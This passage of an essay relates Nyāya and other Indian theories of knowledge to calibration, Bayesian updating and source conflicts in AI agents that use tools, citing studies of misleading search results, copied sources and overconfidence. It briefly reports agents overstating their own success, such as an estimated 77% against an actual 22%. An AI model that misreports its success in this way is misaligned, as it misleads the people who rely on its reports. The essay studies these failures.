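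None of the five grounds for doubt in the Nyāya list concerns what is at stake. An agent may not need to settle a doubt about paper bags, but if it is ordering for a large wedding, it should check even a reading that looks normal. The list helps the agent estimate the probability of an error (p), but the agent's designers have to supply the harm an error would do (L) and the time or money a check would take (c).

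### When the tool keeps misleading the agent

Accepting a claim until it is defeated relies on contrary evidence turning up. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions where it often did not. The agents answered questions that require combining facts from several pages (HotpotQA) or judged whether claims were true (FEVER). They could search a collection of Wikipedia pages for up to eight steps. The conditions differed only in what the searches returned, which was proper evidence in the first, no evidence in the second, and persistently paragraphs from the wrong pages in the third. A smaller test used a calculator that changed whole-number results by about 10%.

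The HotpotQA scores measure, from 0 to 100, how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Correct returns | No returns | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
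| FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Arithmetic with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every case, the agent did worse with misleading returns than with none. A better search tool raised Qwen's HotpotQA score with correct returns to 54.9 but left its score with misleading returns at 4.8. The score with wrong pages that looked relevant was nearly as low, at 9.5.

The agents may have scored low without believing what they read. With misleading returns, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it may often have run out while still searching. Random guessing on FEVER should also score much better than 3.1%, which suggests that many agents either gave no answer or answered that the evidence was insufficient. The models are also old and mostly small. Yang and colleagues found that frontier models also adopt false search results, but did not measure whether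 they would have done better with no results.

The most relevant result for accepting until defeated comes from another condition, in which only the first search was misleading. Qwen scored 39.1 in that condition, well above the 22.3 it scored without any search results. An early mistake did limited damage as long as later searches could correct it. Accepting until defeated therefore suits an agent with several independent sources much better than one that depends on a single tool.

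The evidence for checking sources when doubt arises is mixed. The agents often had grounds for doubt from the start. A simple statistical model could use the first search alone to partly predict which attempts would fail, from clues such as whether the returned page's title shared words with the question. But warning the agents that their tools might be unreliable raised HotpotQA scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points when 30% to 70% of the tools' outputs were misleading. Yang and colleagues' instruction to verify conflicting outputs had a similarly modest effect.

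Expressing doubt did not help by itself. Qwen was more likely to fail when it hedged more in its first step. These agents could voice a doubt and continue as before, whereas Vātsyāyana assumed that doubt would stop people from acting.

Rejecting a bad return also helps only if the agent has something better to use. The researchers tried a filter that ran each search twice and passed on the result only if the two returns largely matched. Qwen's score rose by 0.5 to 5.9 points, while Llama's fell by 1.7 to 4.8. Llama could answer almost nothing without search results, so it had little to use when the filter rejected one. With 70% of returns misleading, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 27.8 points on questions it could usually answer from memory and made no clear difference on the ones it couldn't.

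### Circular checking

The filter let through no misleading returns, partly because the experiment drew the two returns independently. With 30% of returns misleading, both would be sound 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), close to the 51% that the filter accepted. The faulty calculator, by contrast, gave the same wrong number whenever an agent repeated a sum, so the filter would have accepted every one.

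An agent that repeats a query to the same calculator can detect inconsistent answers, but not an error that recurs every time. Similarly, a merchant who reweighs the same gold on the same scales can find out that they are erratic, but not that they always read 10% too high.

A model that checks a fact by asking itself has the same problem. Asking "Are you sure?" adds no new evidence, although it may prompt the model to redo a calculation and find an error. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models are better at fixing mistakes that someone points out than at finding mistakes themselves.

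Circularity is harder to recognise when an agent consults copies, such as websites that share a source or a second agent running on the same model. Suppose a source gives the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions, and a second, equally reliable source agrees with it. If their errors are independent, the probability that the shared answer is wrong falls to about 1.2%. If the second source always copies the first, the probability stays at 10%. If it copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability falls only to about 6%. Kumārila's view that agreement adds nothing is right about pure copies, but an agent that always followed it would ignore good evidence from independent sources.

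One source can check another of the same kind. Vātsyāyana points out that one perception can be the means of knowing about another, just as people learn about the water in a well from the water they draw out of it. A second thermometer can check the first, unless both hang in the same patch of sunlight. A check is useful only if the suspected mistake would not also affect it. If the bakery's stock log gets its figures from the scale, the agent can't learn whether the scale is stuck by comparing the two, so somebody has to look in the bin.

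## Calibration compared with sources that cannot err

An agent deciding whether to check a reading needs to know how likely the reading is to be wrong. The Indian definition of a source of knowledge doesn't provide that probability, because it counts a source as genuine only if it is never wrong. Engineers and many Western philosophers instead accept that every source sometimes errs, and they measure how often.

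### How to measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets three right in each group. Its confidence is accurate in the second group and 30 points too high in the first. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

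ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |c_b − a_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b the number in group b, c_b the average confidence in that group, and a_b the share of its answers that are right. The model's ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The result depends partly on how researchers divide the answers into groups.

The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

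Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The confidence in answer i is p_i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The model's score is 0.285, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. If a model has a probability q of being right and states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse.

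Good calibration doesn't require any knowledge. If half the questions in a yes-or-no set have the answer "yes", a forecaster who gives "yes" a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated, even if they know nothing about any of the questions. The table compares this forecaster with two who know more.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| States 50% every time | 0 | 0.25 |
| Is right 80% of the time and states 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
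| Is right 80% of the time and states 99% | 0.19 | 0.196 |

The overconfident forecaster is more useful than the ignorant one, especially to a listener who knows the record and can read "99%" as 80%.

Researchers also test whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. They measure this with AUROC, the probability that the model gave more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 1 means the model was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

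### What a report adds to a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a statement is true (T) after a source reports it (R):

P(T|R) = P(R|T)P(T) / [P(R|T)P(T) + P(R|not T)P(not T)]

P(T) is the probability before the report, and P(R|T) is the probability that the source would make the report if the statement were true.

Suppose an online directory is wrong 10% of the time about whether a shop opens on a given day, both for shops that open and for shops that don't. Half the shops in a town open on Sundays. If the directory lists a shop in the town as open on Sundays, the probability that it opens rises from 50% to 90%. If a second, independent directory with the same error rate also lists it as open, the probability rises to about 98.8%. A directory that copied its listing from the first would leave the probability at 90%.

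The starting point matters just as much. If only 1% of shops open on Christmas Day, then out of 1,000 shops the directory correctly lists as open 9 of the 10 that open and wrongly lists as open 99 of the 990 that don't. Only 9 of the 108 shops listed as open, about 8%, are open. Three independent directories would have to list a shop as open to raise that probability to 88%. Nyāya has a name for a reason whose conclusion people already know to be false, but no way to allow for a conclusion that is merely unlikely. Hume's approach to testimony fits Bayes' rule more easily because it takes the error rate from an observed record.

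Many real reports are only partly independent of each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for numerical estimates. If k estimates have normally distributed errors of equal spread, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For example, three estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones.

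Shao and colleagues then tested a common safeguard, telling a model to count each source only once. They gave models six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and stated the exact error rates and how far reports from the same source depended on each other. In 744 cases, reports from the same source erred independently. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all of these cases, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. The answers worsened by almost as much as the error built into the rule, so they must have been nearly perfect without the instruction. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

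Web pages rarely come with such information. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. They also gave four models false claims about invented people. When three outlets carried the same text instead of one, acceptance by two small models rose from 6% to 71% (Llama 3.2) and from 21% to 90% (phi4). A note explaining that all three were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate.

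Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after a single report and none after three reprints with the note. By Bayes' rule, the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%, so Gemini overcorrected. But the forced choice between true and false exaggerates the overcorrection. When Gemini could also answer "Unsure", it did so for 89% of the single reports and for all the reprints with the note.

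Agreement between a model and an apparently separate source can also be weaker confirmation than it seems, because both may have learned the same mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already found plausible.

### Sources that never err

If a source never errs, the probability that it reports a claim when the claim is false, P(R|not T), is zero. Bayes' rule then raises any nonzero starting probability to 100% once the source reports the claim. Nyāya philosophers held that a pramāṇa, or source of knowledge, never errs, and they meant this strictly. *Parasitism and Disjunctivism in Nyāya Epistemology* (Dasti, 2012) quotes Uddyotakara: "That which errs is not a pramāṇa." Vācaspati added that nothing, at any time or place, will contradict what a source presents. Jayanta extended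 the words "does not err" from the definition of perception to all four Nyāya sources.

It is difficult to tell whether a source is genuine. If an agent is 90% sure that a directory entry saying a shop is open is genuine testimony, and thinks the entry is false otherwise, it should be 90% sure that the shop is open. Defining genuine testimony as unable to err moves the uncertainty from the shop to the source without reducing it.

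Some scholars have therefore doubted that Nyāya philosophers meant what they wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonardon Ganeri argues that Gaṅgeśa's sources are natural processes and so must be able to go wrong. Dasti defends the literal reading by comparing it with disjunctivism, a view he associates mainly with the contemporary philosopher John McDowell. On this view, seeing a man in the distance and mistaking a post for a man are different kinds of event, even if they feel exactly alike, because the man himself is present to the observer in the first and there is only an appearance in the second. On the rival view, both events share a neutral core, an experience as of a man, and differ only in whether a man is there.

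Nyāya supports its side by arguing that error depends on truth. A person can mistake a post for a man only if he already has the idea of a man, which he must have got by seeing one. Likewise, people know that the things in dreams are unreal only by contrast with what they find when awake. Dasti concedes that the argument about ideas doesn't refute an idealist, because the idea of a man could have come from an earlier experience that was also false. The argument from dreams is stronger, but it shows at most that some perceptions are true. True and false perceptions could still come from the same source.

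Tyler Burge, another contemporary philosopher, objects that vision science finds that accurate and mistaken perception have something in common. Duncan Pritchard accepts that the two may be alike as mental states but holds that they give a person different grounds for belief. In *The Nyāya Argument for Disjunctivism*, Schiller concludes that a modified version of the argument may be defensible.

For an agent, the more pressing objection is that the believer can't tell the two events apart. Suppose two bakery agents both receive the reading "40 kg", one from a working scale and one from a stuck scale. On the disjunctive view, only the first has a genuine observation. But if nothing else in their inputs differs, they should be equally willing to check. Both readings have the same calibrated probability, because calibration is measured across all the cases an agent can't tell apart. The Nyāya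 account explains what the first agent has achieved, but gives neither agent a way to find out which one it is.

### Goldman and the choice of process

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman developed the best-known Western theory based on how beliefs arise. Sylvan compares his early causal theory of knowing with Nyāya. Goldman later proposed process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. As in Nyāya, the believer doesn't have to prove that the process is good. But in reliabilism, a good process can sometimes produce a false belief. Someone misled by the directory that is right 90% of the time therefore has a justified false belief, while in Nyāya the directory's wrong entry would count only as a semblance of testimony.

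Critics ask which process Goldman should measure, which is known as the generality problem. Suppose web searches give the right answer 90% of the time, searches for opening hours 80%, and searches for opening hours on public holidays 50%. A search for a shop's hours on Christmas Day belongs to all three groups, so it seems to have three reliabilities. If the process is just this one search, its reliability is either 100% or 0%. Reliabilism then comes very close to the Indian definition, because any search that gives a wrong answer counts as unreliable.

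Nyāya offers a partial answer to how processes should be classified. Dasti notes that it treats perception, inference, comparison and testimony as something like natural kinds, so the correct classification doesn't depend on anyone's choice. But testimony includes both civil registries and gossip, so an error rate for the whole class would be of little use.

The best choice is usually the narrowest relevant group with enough recorded cases. If 7 out of 10 holiday searches were right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 89%. If 700 out of 1,000 were right, it is probably between 67% and 73%. Beisbart suggests that the record of AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, justifies believing its next prediction. That is reasonable for a typical protein, but for an unusual one, AlphaFold 2's record on similar proteins would be better evidence.

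### True by accident

In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Indian philosophers had long discussed similar cases. In one, a man mistakes mist for smoke and correctly concludes that the hill is on fire. Das explains that early Nyāya authors would have denied that he knows this. His reason was smoke, but there is no smoke on the hill, so his reason is unestablished and he has only a semblance of inference.

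In another of Das's examples, somebody sees a horned animal far away, believes that all horned animals are cows, and correctly concludes that this one is a cow. The animal does have horns, but so do goats, so having horns is a deviating reason. The man in the first example should look at the hill again, whereas this person should learn about other animals.

Such cases were awkward for later Nyāya philosophers. They defined knowledge as true cognition other than recollection, which would include lucky conclusions, but they also held that the causes of knowledge could not have produced an error, which would rule these conclusions out. Śrīharṣa exploited this conflict. Gaṅgeśa resolved it by counting the man's conclusion about the hill as knowledge, because it attributes fire to the hill and the hill is on fire. Opponents could object that the man is thinking of the fire that goes with his imaginary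 smoke, so his conclusion is false. Gaṅgeśa replied that there is no evidence for a second fire, and that the man may later recognise the fire on the hill as the one he inferred.

Das calls Gaṅgeśa's position localism because it allows a belief to count as knowledge despite mistakes further back in its history. This saves the definition but has a serious drawback. The man will reason the same way tomorrow, when there may be mist and no fire, and the early diagnosis identifies what he needs to correct.

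Calibration scores also can't detect this kind of luck. Suppose an agent looks up whether a bakery opens on Sundays, reads the page of another bakery with the same name, and gives the right answer by coincidence. Its Brier score is the same as if it had found the right page. A habit of reading the wrong page would probably lower the agent's score over hundreds of questions, but the cause couldn't be identified from the score. Someone who inspects this one search can see that the reason is unestablished, even though the answer is right.

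### Confidence in agents that use tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools make a model overconfident. It compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, working alone, with a tool, and with a tool after further training in using it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for mathematics. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

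| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025, code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500, code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because code often produces an error message when something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model becomes more confident simply because it has searched.

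This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because each tool was used on a different kind of question. Calibration also depends on more than confidence in wrong answers. On MATH-500, giving the model code without further training cut its accuracy from 63.4% to 48.6%. Its confidence in wrong answers fell much less, so its overall calibration may have become worse. The result with training is more convincing, because accuracy rose to 77.0% and confidence in wrong answers fell, though the model was still about 89% confident when it was wrong.

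Xuan and colleagues also tried to train away the overconfidence. They used a reward from Damani and colleagues (2025), who had argued that rewarding a model only for right answers encourages it to guess, and had added a Brier penalty. With this reward, the small model's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The model had become better calibrated without becoming more useful, like the forecaster who always states 50%. Under this reward, an answer given with no confidence earns no more for being right than for being wrong. When Xuan and colleagues changed the reward so that every right answer earned more than any wrong one, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 45.5% and ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303.

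### How well calibrated recent models are

On short questions, the best models of early 2026 did about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations, and others were nearly impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options with 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. These scores partly reflect accuracy, since a model can improve its score by answering easy calculations correctly with high confidence.

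Models are much worse at predicting whether they will succeed at long, difficult work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Of the 87 that remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones, the model settled nine, which is impressive but far fewer than the 54 its forecasts implied.

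| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.093 it would have received for stating 10% for every conjecture. It was much better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. Selecting problems that the model considers promising may make it look worse than it is, because they will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

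Agents show the same pattern on other tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini estimated after finishing its work that it had succeeded 77% of the time, but its actual success rate was 22%. Agents tended to be best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in their work, though they remained overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence was useful for ranking but too high to use as a probability. Developers can recalibrate it by replacing each stated figure with the success rate observed at that confidence level. For the conjectures, "80–89%" would become 38%, although three successes out of eight are weak evidence.

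A more accurate confidence estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents on small artificial versions of the internet. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question under normal conditions and 6.61 when the search results included planted misinformation. Models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

### What each approach supplies

An agent can use calibration and Bayes' rule to work out how strongly to believe a claim and how much to revise that belief after another report. These methods require a record of similar cases with checked answers, and they can't explain a particular failure. The Nyāya account explains such failures, and it can also be used to criticize an answer that happens to be right. But it includes no error rates, and its diagnosis requires someone who can inspect the process and compare it with the facts.

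Khaitan and colleagues used both kinds of evidence. Their figures show how far to discount the model's forecasts. They also examined its failed attempts and found that it had repeatedly mistaken a plausible way of simplifying a conjecture for a complete proof. A mathematician who knows about this fault can ask which steps the model still has to prove, rather than relying on the figures alone and discounting every forecast.

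Developers could also use the faults Nyāya identifies to decide which error rates to measure. For searches, they could separately record how often an agent reads a page about the wrong thing, relies on a rule that has exceptions, or overlooks an equally good source that disagrees, since each error would need a different check.

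## Which source prevails in a conflict

Two sources may still disagree after an agent has checked them. Indian philosophical texts only partly support the common view that they settle such conflicts by rank, with perception first, inference second and testimony last.

### Whether perception comes first

The usual evidence for ranking the sources is Vātsyāyana's comment on *Nyāya-sūtra* 1.1.3, in which a man hears of a fire, infers it from smoke and then sees it. Vātsyāyana calls perception the foremost source there, but the man's three sources all agree, so the example explains only why he stops enquiring once he sees the fire. It doesn't show which source should prevail when they conflict, as when a neighbour reports a fire on a hill that looks bare.

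Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya add that Nyāya called perception the "eldest" of the sources because none of the others could work without it. That dependence doesn't mean perception prevails in a conflict either, since a source can need perception in general and still correct a particular perception.

A ranking also fits poorly with the Nyāya definition of a source. If genuine sources never err, they can never contradict each other. When sight and testimony conflict, at least one is only a semblance of a source, and the person has to find out which. A ranking can't settle this, because genuine testimony is better than a semblance of perception even if perception ranks higher.

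Indian authors had stock examples of nearly every outcome:

| What gives way | What prevails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Perception | Someone argues that fire is cold because it is a substance, but touching it shows that it is hot |
| Inference | Testimony | Someone argues that a human skull is ritually pure because it comes from a living being, like a conch shell, but scripture calls it impure |
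| Perception | Inference | A lamp's flame looks like one lasting thing, but the oil keeps burning away, so it must be a series of flames |
| Perception | Testimony | A man sees a snake, and a friend tells him that it is a rope |
| Testimony, taken literally | Perception | A Vedic text calls the sacrificial post the sun, but anyone can see that it is a post |

Vātsyāyana wrote that an inference which contradicts perception or scripture is only a semblance of reasoning. This places scripture, one kind of testimony, above inference, which reverses the supposed ranking of those two sources. Perception usually has the advantage because fewer steps separate it from its object, but any particular perception can lack that advantage.

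### Shared objects and separate domains

Vātsyāyana was more interested in whether several sources can bear on the same object. He thought they sometimes can, as with the fire, but that in other cases only one can. Ordinary people know only from scripture that the Agnihotra, a Vedic offering, leads to heaven. Someone who hears thunder has to infer the cloud. A person looking at his own hand knows it by perception, without inference or testimony.

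The Buddhist epistemologists denied that sources ever overlap. They held that perception grasps only unique particulars, while inference grasps only general features, which the mind constructs. Seeing a fire and inferring one therefore have different objects. Uddyotakara replied that some objects have both particular and general features, such as a jar, which a person can see and then touch. His opponents also objected that a second source would be redundant once the first had made the object known. He answered that each source presents the object in a different way.

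Nyāya has the better account of ordinary disagreement between sources. A man who infers a fire, climbs the hill and finds none learns that his conclusion was false, which is hard to explain if inference and perception never have the same object. Jayanta argued that the Buddhists couldn't establish the validity of inference without accepting that sources can share an object.

Separate domains make more sense for claims that people can't check in the usual ways. Dharmakīrti used them to examine scriptures, sorting what a scripture teaches by how accessible it is:

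1. Teachings about observable things must agree with perception.
2. Teachings about things that people can infer, such as the Buddhist truths about suffering and its causes, must stand up to inference.
3. Teachings about things beyond both, such as exactly which deed leads to which rebirth, must not contradict anything else the scripture teaches.

People should rely on perception and inference for anything they can observe or infer, even if scripture also covers it. Scripture guides them only on other matters, and Dharmakīrti admitted that passing these tests doesn't prove a scripture right about those. The consistency requirement is especially weak, because a careful forger can meet it. But the tests do catch a text that is wrong about things anyone can check, and such errors are a good reason not to follow the text on things they can't.

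### Madhva's dependence rule

The hardest conflict for Indian philosophers was between scripture and perception. Advaita Vedānta teaches that only *brahman*, a consciousness without qualities, is ultimately real, and that the everyday world has a merely practical existence until someone realises this. Yet everybody perceives a world of many separate things. According to Williams's *Existence and Perception in Medieval Vedānta* (2024), Madhva's teachers tried to train him in Advaita. Madhva (1238–1317) rejected it and founded the dualist branch of Vedānta, which holds that the world is as real as God, although it depends on him.

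Madhva argued that a source cannot overturn a source it depends on. As the *History of Indian Philosophy* explains, he held that scripture depends on perception and inference, and that inference depends on perception. If experience were invalid, people's experience of scripture's validity would be invalid too. So when a text seems to contradict what everyone perceives, interpreters have to find another meaning for it.

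He also gave weight to how many experiences agree. If a man sees silver in the distance, but looking closely and touching it both show that it is a shell, the two later experiences override the first. Counting is reasonable here because sight and touch tend to go wrong for different reasons.

Taken literally, the dependence rule is too strong. Suppose a short-sighted man reads a letter from his optician saying that he can't make out faces across the street. He needs his eyes to read the letter, but it can still rightly overturn his belief that he saw his cousin there. It could not persuade him that he can't read, because if he couldn't, he would have no reason to believe the letter. The rule holds between a claim and the particular ability or evidence behind it, but not between whole sources.

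### The later cognition

Advaita philosophers took a rival rule from the Mīmāṃsā treatment of accidents in ritual. At one point in the soma sacrifice, the priests walk in a line, each holding on to the one in front. If the priest called the *udgātṛ* lets go, the patron of the sacrifice must complete it without paying the priests and then perform it again. If the *pratihartṛ* lets go, the patron must give away everything he owns. If both let go, one after the other, the patron can't follow both instructions, and Mīmāṃsā holds that the later accident determines which one he follows.

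*Application of pUrvamImAMsA nyAya to advaita vedanta*, Anand's post to an Advaita mailing list, describes how the philosopher Ānandabodha extended this rule to cognitions. Perception first convinces people that the world is real. Later they study the Upaniṣads, and the resulting cognition of non-duality cancels the earlier one, much as a second look cancels the perception of silver.

Kumar (2011) objected in the same discussion that a later cognition does not always cancel an earlier one. Someone might see a rope clearly at noon and mistake it for a snake at dusk, but nobody thinks the second perception should prevail just because it came later. The second look at the shell prevails because the man is closer and can see better.

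The Mīmāṃsā philosopher Kumārila held that a later cognition prevails over an earlier one only when the two arise independently. If the later one depends on the earlier, the earlier prevails. For example, one Vedic passage begins with the origins of the three Vedas and ends with an instruction to recite the *ṛc* aloud. *Ṛc* normally means a verse of a certain kind, but interpreters take it here to mean the whole *Ṛgveda* because the passage opens with the Vedas.

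With this limit, the rule is compatible with Madhva's, and the dispute is over whether scripture depends on the perception that it supposedly cancels. Vācaspati Miśra, who wrote for Advaita as well as for Nyāya, argued in his *Bhāmatī* that people need perception to work for practical purposes to hear the words of scripture, and that scripture doesn't contradict this. Scripture cancels only the belief that perceived things are ultimately real, and nobody needs that belief to hear a sentence.

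Vācaspati added that people can reach the truth through a mistake. In Sanskrit, *naga* can mean a tree and *nāga* an elephant. He held that vowel length belongs to the sound, not the letter, so hearers who attribute it to the letter are wrong. They still understand correctly whether the speaker means a tree or an elephant.

The optician's letter supports Vācaspati's general point, because the short-sighted man must use his eyes to read a letter that corrects what he sees at a distance. Vācaspati's application of the point to scripture is less convincing. The man can cross the street and look again, but nobody can step outside perception to check whether everything they perceive falls short of ultimate reality. The argument shows that scripture could cancel the belief that what we perceive is ultimately real without undermining itself, but it gives no independent reason to think that scripture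 is right.

### How far scripture could go against perception

Even Advaita philosophers did not treat scripture as an authority on ordinary facts. In his commentary on the *Bhagavad Gītā*, Śaṅkara wrote that a hundred Vedic texts declaring fire to be cold would carry no authority. If scripture did contain such a statement, he argued, readers should assume that it meant something else. He regarded scripture as an authority only on matters that the other sources cannot reach.

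Vācaspati agreed that a thousand texts could not turn a pot into a cloth. He held that scripture is stronger than perception only where it states what it is meant to teach. One Vedic text, for example, calls the sacrificer a bundle of grass, and everybody reads this as a figure of speech because the sacrificer is plainly a man. Scripture therefore prevails on non-duality, which Vācaspati considered its central teaching, but not on incidental statements that conflict with perception.

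The qualification is a reasonable rule of interpretation, because passing remarks are often imprecise, but when it is used to settle conflicts, the outcome depends mostly on which teaching the interpreter considers central. Madhva read the same Upaniṣads and found a different central teaching, one that perception supports.

### Suppositional reasoning

When both sides of a dispute had a respectable source and none of these rules settled it, Indian philosophers turned to suppositional reasoning (*tarka*). A person supposes the rival claim is true and works out what would follow. If the result is unacceptable, the presumption shifts in favor of the person's own claim.

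Vātsyāyana's example concerns the cause of birth, which might be impermanent, permanent, or nonexistent. If the cause were permanent, it would never stop producing births, and nobody could escape. If births had no cause, there would be nothing to remove to end them. Only an impermanent cause leaves liberation possible, which favours the view that birth results from past actions.

This argument would not persuade someone who doubts that liberation is possible, and Vātsyāyana did not offer it as a proof. He held that suppositional reasoning aids the sources of knowledge but is not one itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises, a claim needs at least apparent support from a source before such reasoning can help it. Showing that the alternative is absurd is therefore not enough to establish a claim.

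Udayana listed the faults that a person can expose through suppositional reasoning. A claim may presuppose itself, two claims may presuppose each other, or a longer chain of claims may be circular. A claim may also lead to an infinite regress or to some other consequence that its defender can't accept. A seventeenth-century textbook lists ten kinds of suppositional reasoning, including simplicity, which lets a person prefer the explanation that assumes less.

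### One conflict under four rules

On a Wednesday, a user asks an agent what time the town library closes the next day. Based on its training alone, the agent would answer 8 p.m. A search finds the library's page, updated on Monday, which gives 6 p.m. The user objects that she was there last Thursday and the staff locked up at 7 p.m.

| Rule | Verdict on tomorrow's closing time |
|---|---|
| Several sources may bear on one object (Nyāya) | No winner yet; look for something closer to the fact, for instance by ringing the library |
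| Each source has its own domain (Buddhists) | The user's sighting covers last Thursday only; tomorrow's time is a matter for inference |
| A source cannot overturn one on which it depends (Madhva) | 8 p.m. if taken literally; no verdict if applied claim by claim |
| A later cognition cancels an earlier one (Mīmāṃsā, Advaita) | 7 p.m. by order of arrival; 6 p.m. by date of the information |

Under the Buddhist division, the user perceived only one closing, and nobody has perceived tomorrow's. Simply ranking perception above testimony therefore doesn't justify answering 7 p.m. Her observation and the library's page can both be right if the hours changed on Monday.

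The dependence rule gives its odd result because the agent uses its trained weights to read both the page and the user's message. If nothing that depends on the weights could overturn them, no document could ever correct a model's memory. But reading the page requires the model's grasp of English, not its belief about the library, so the page can correct that belief, just as the letter corrected the short-sighted man. None of the three claims appears to rest on another, so the rule doesn't apply. It would apply if the user had said, "It's seven, I saw it on their website last month." Her claim would then depend on the library's page, and the current version of the page should replace it.

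It is wrong to apply the later-cognition rule by order of arrival. If the agent had asked the user first and searched afterwards, the answer would have changed from 7 to 6 p.m. just because the agent did things in a different order. The date of the information is more relevant. The mild preference for documents that Li and colleagues measured in language models would also favour 6 p.m. here, but it would do so even if the page were ten years old.

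Suppositional reasoning helps settle the conflict. If the library closes at 7 tomorrow, its staff posted the wrong time on their own page two days ago. If it closes at 6, the user saw the old hours last week, and the model remembers still older ones. The second supposition explains all three claims without assuming that anyone made a mistake. The agent should answer 6 p.m. and suggest calling ahead if the user has a long journey.

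### Authority to inform and authority to command

The user might also tell the agent, "Put seven in my calendar." She is entitled to decide what goes in her calendar, even if she is wrong about the library. *Reliability of a Speaker and Recognition of a Listener* (Rostalska 2017) compares Nyāya with the work of the Polish logician Józef Maria Bocheński (1902–1995), who distinguished authority about facts from authority to give instructions.

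Bocheński treats authority as a relation between a speaker, a listener and a field. The speaker is an authority for the listener if the listener accepts in principle whatever the speaker announces within that field. Epistemic authority belongs to someone who knows the field better and consists of statements, while deontic authority belongs to someone in charge and consists of directives. An expert witness, for example, can inform a court about a wound but can't sentence anyone. People often confuse the two, as when a manager assumes that the right to give orders makes him an expert.

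Rostalska finds a rough parallel in the Nyāya distinction between the statements of reliable speakers and Vedic prescriptions. In a footnote contributed to the article, Elisa Freschi points out that Mīmāṃsā offers a closer one, since the Bhāṭṭa branch holds that ordinary language conveys facts while the Veda conveys commands. Nyāya authors thought that both convey facts. In their view, a person who wants heaven should perform the Agnihotra because the Veda's author knows that it works.

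That suits a doctor's orders, which deserve obedience only if the doctor knows medicine, but not the user's instruction about the calendar, which would be just as binding if she didn't know when the library closed. The agent should still mention the discrepancy before she misses closing time.

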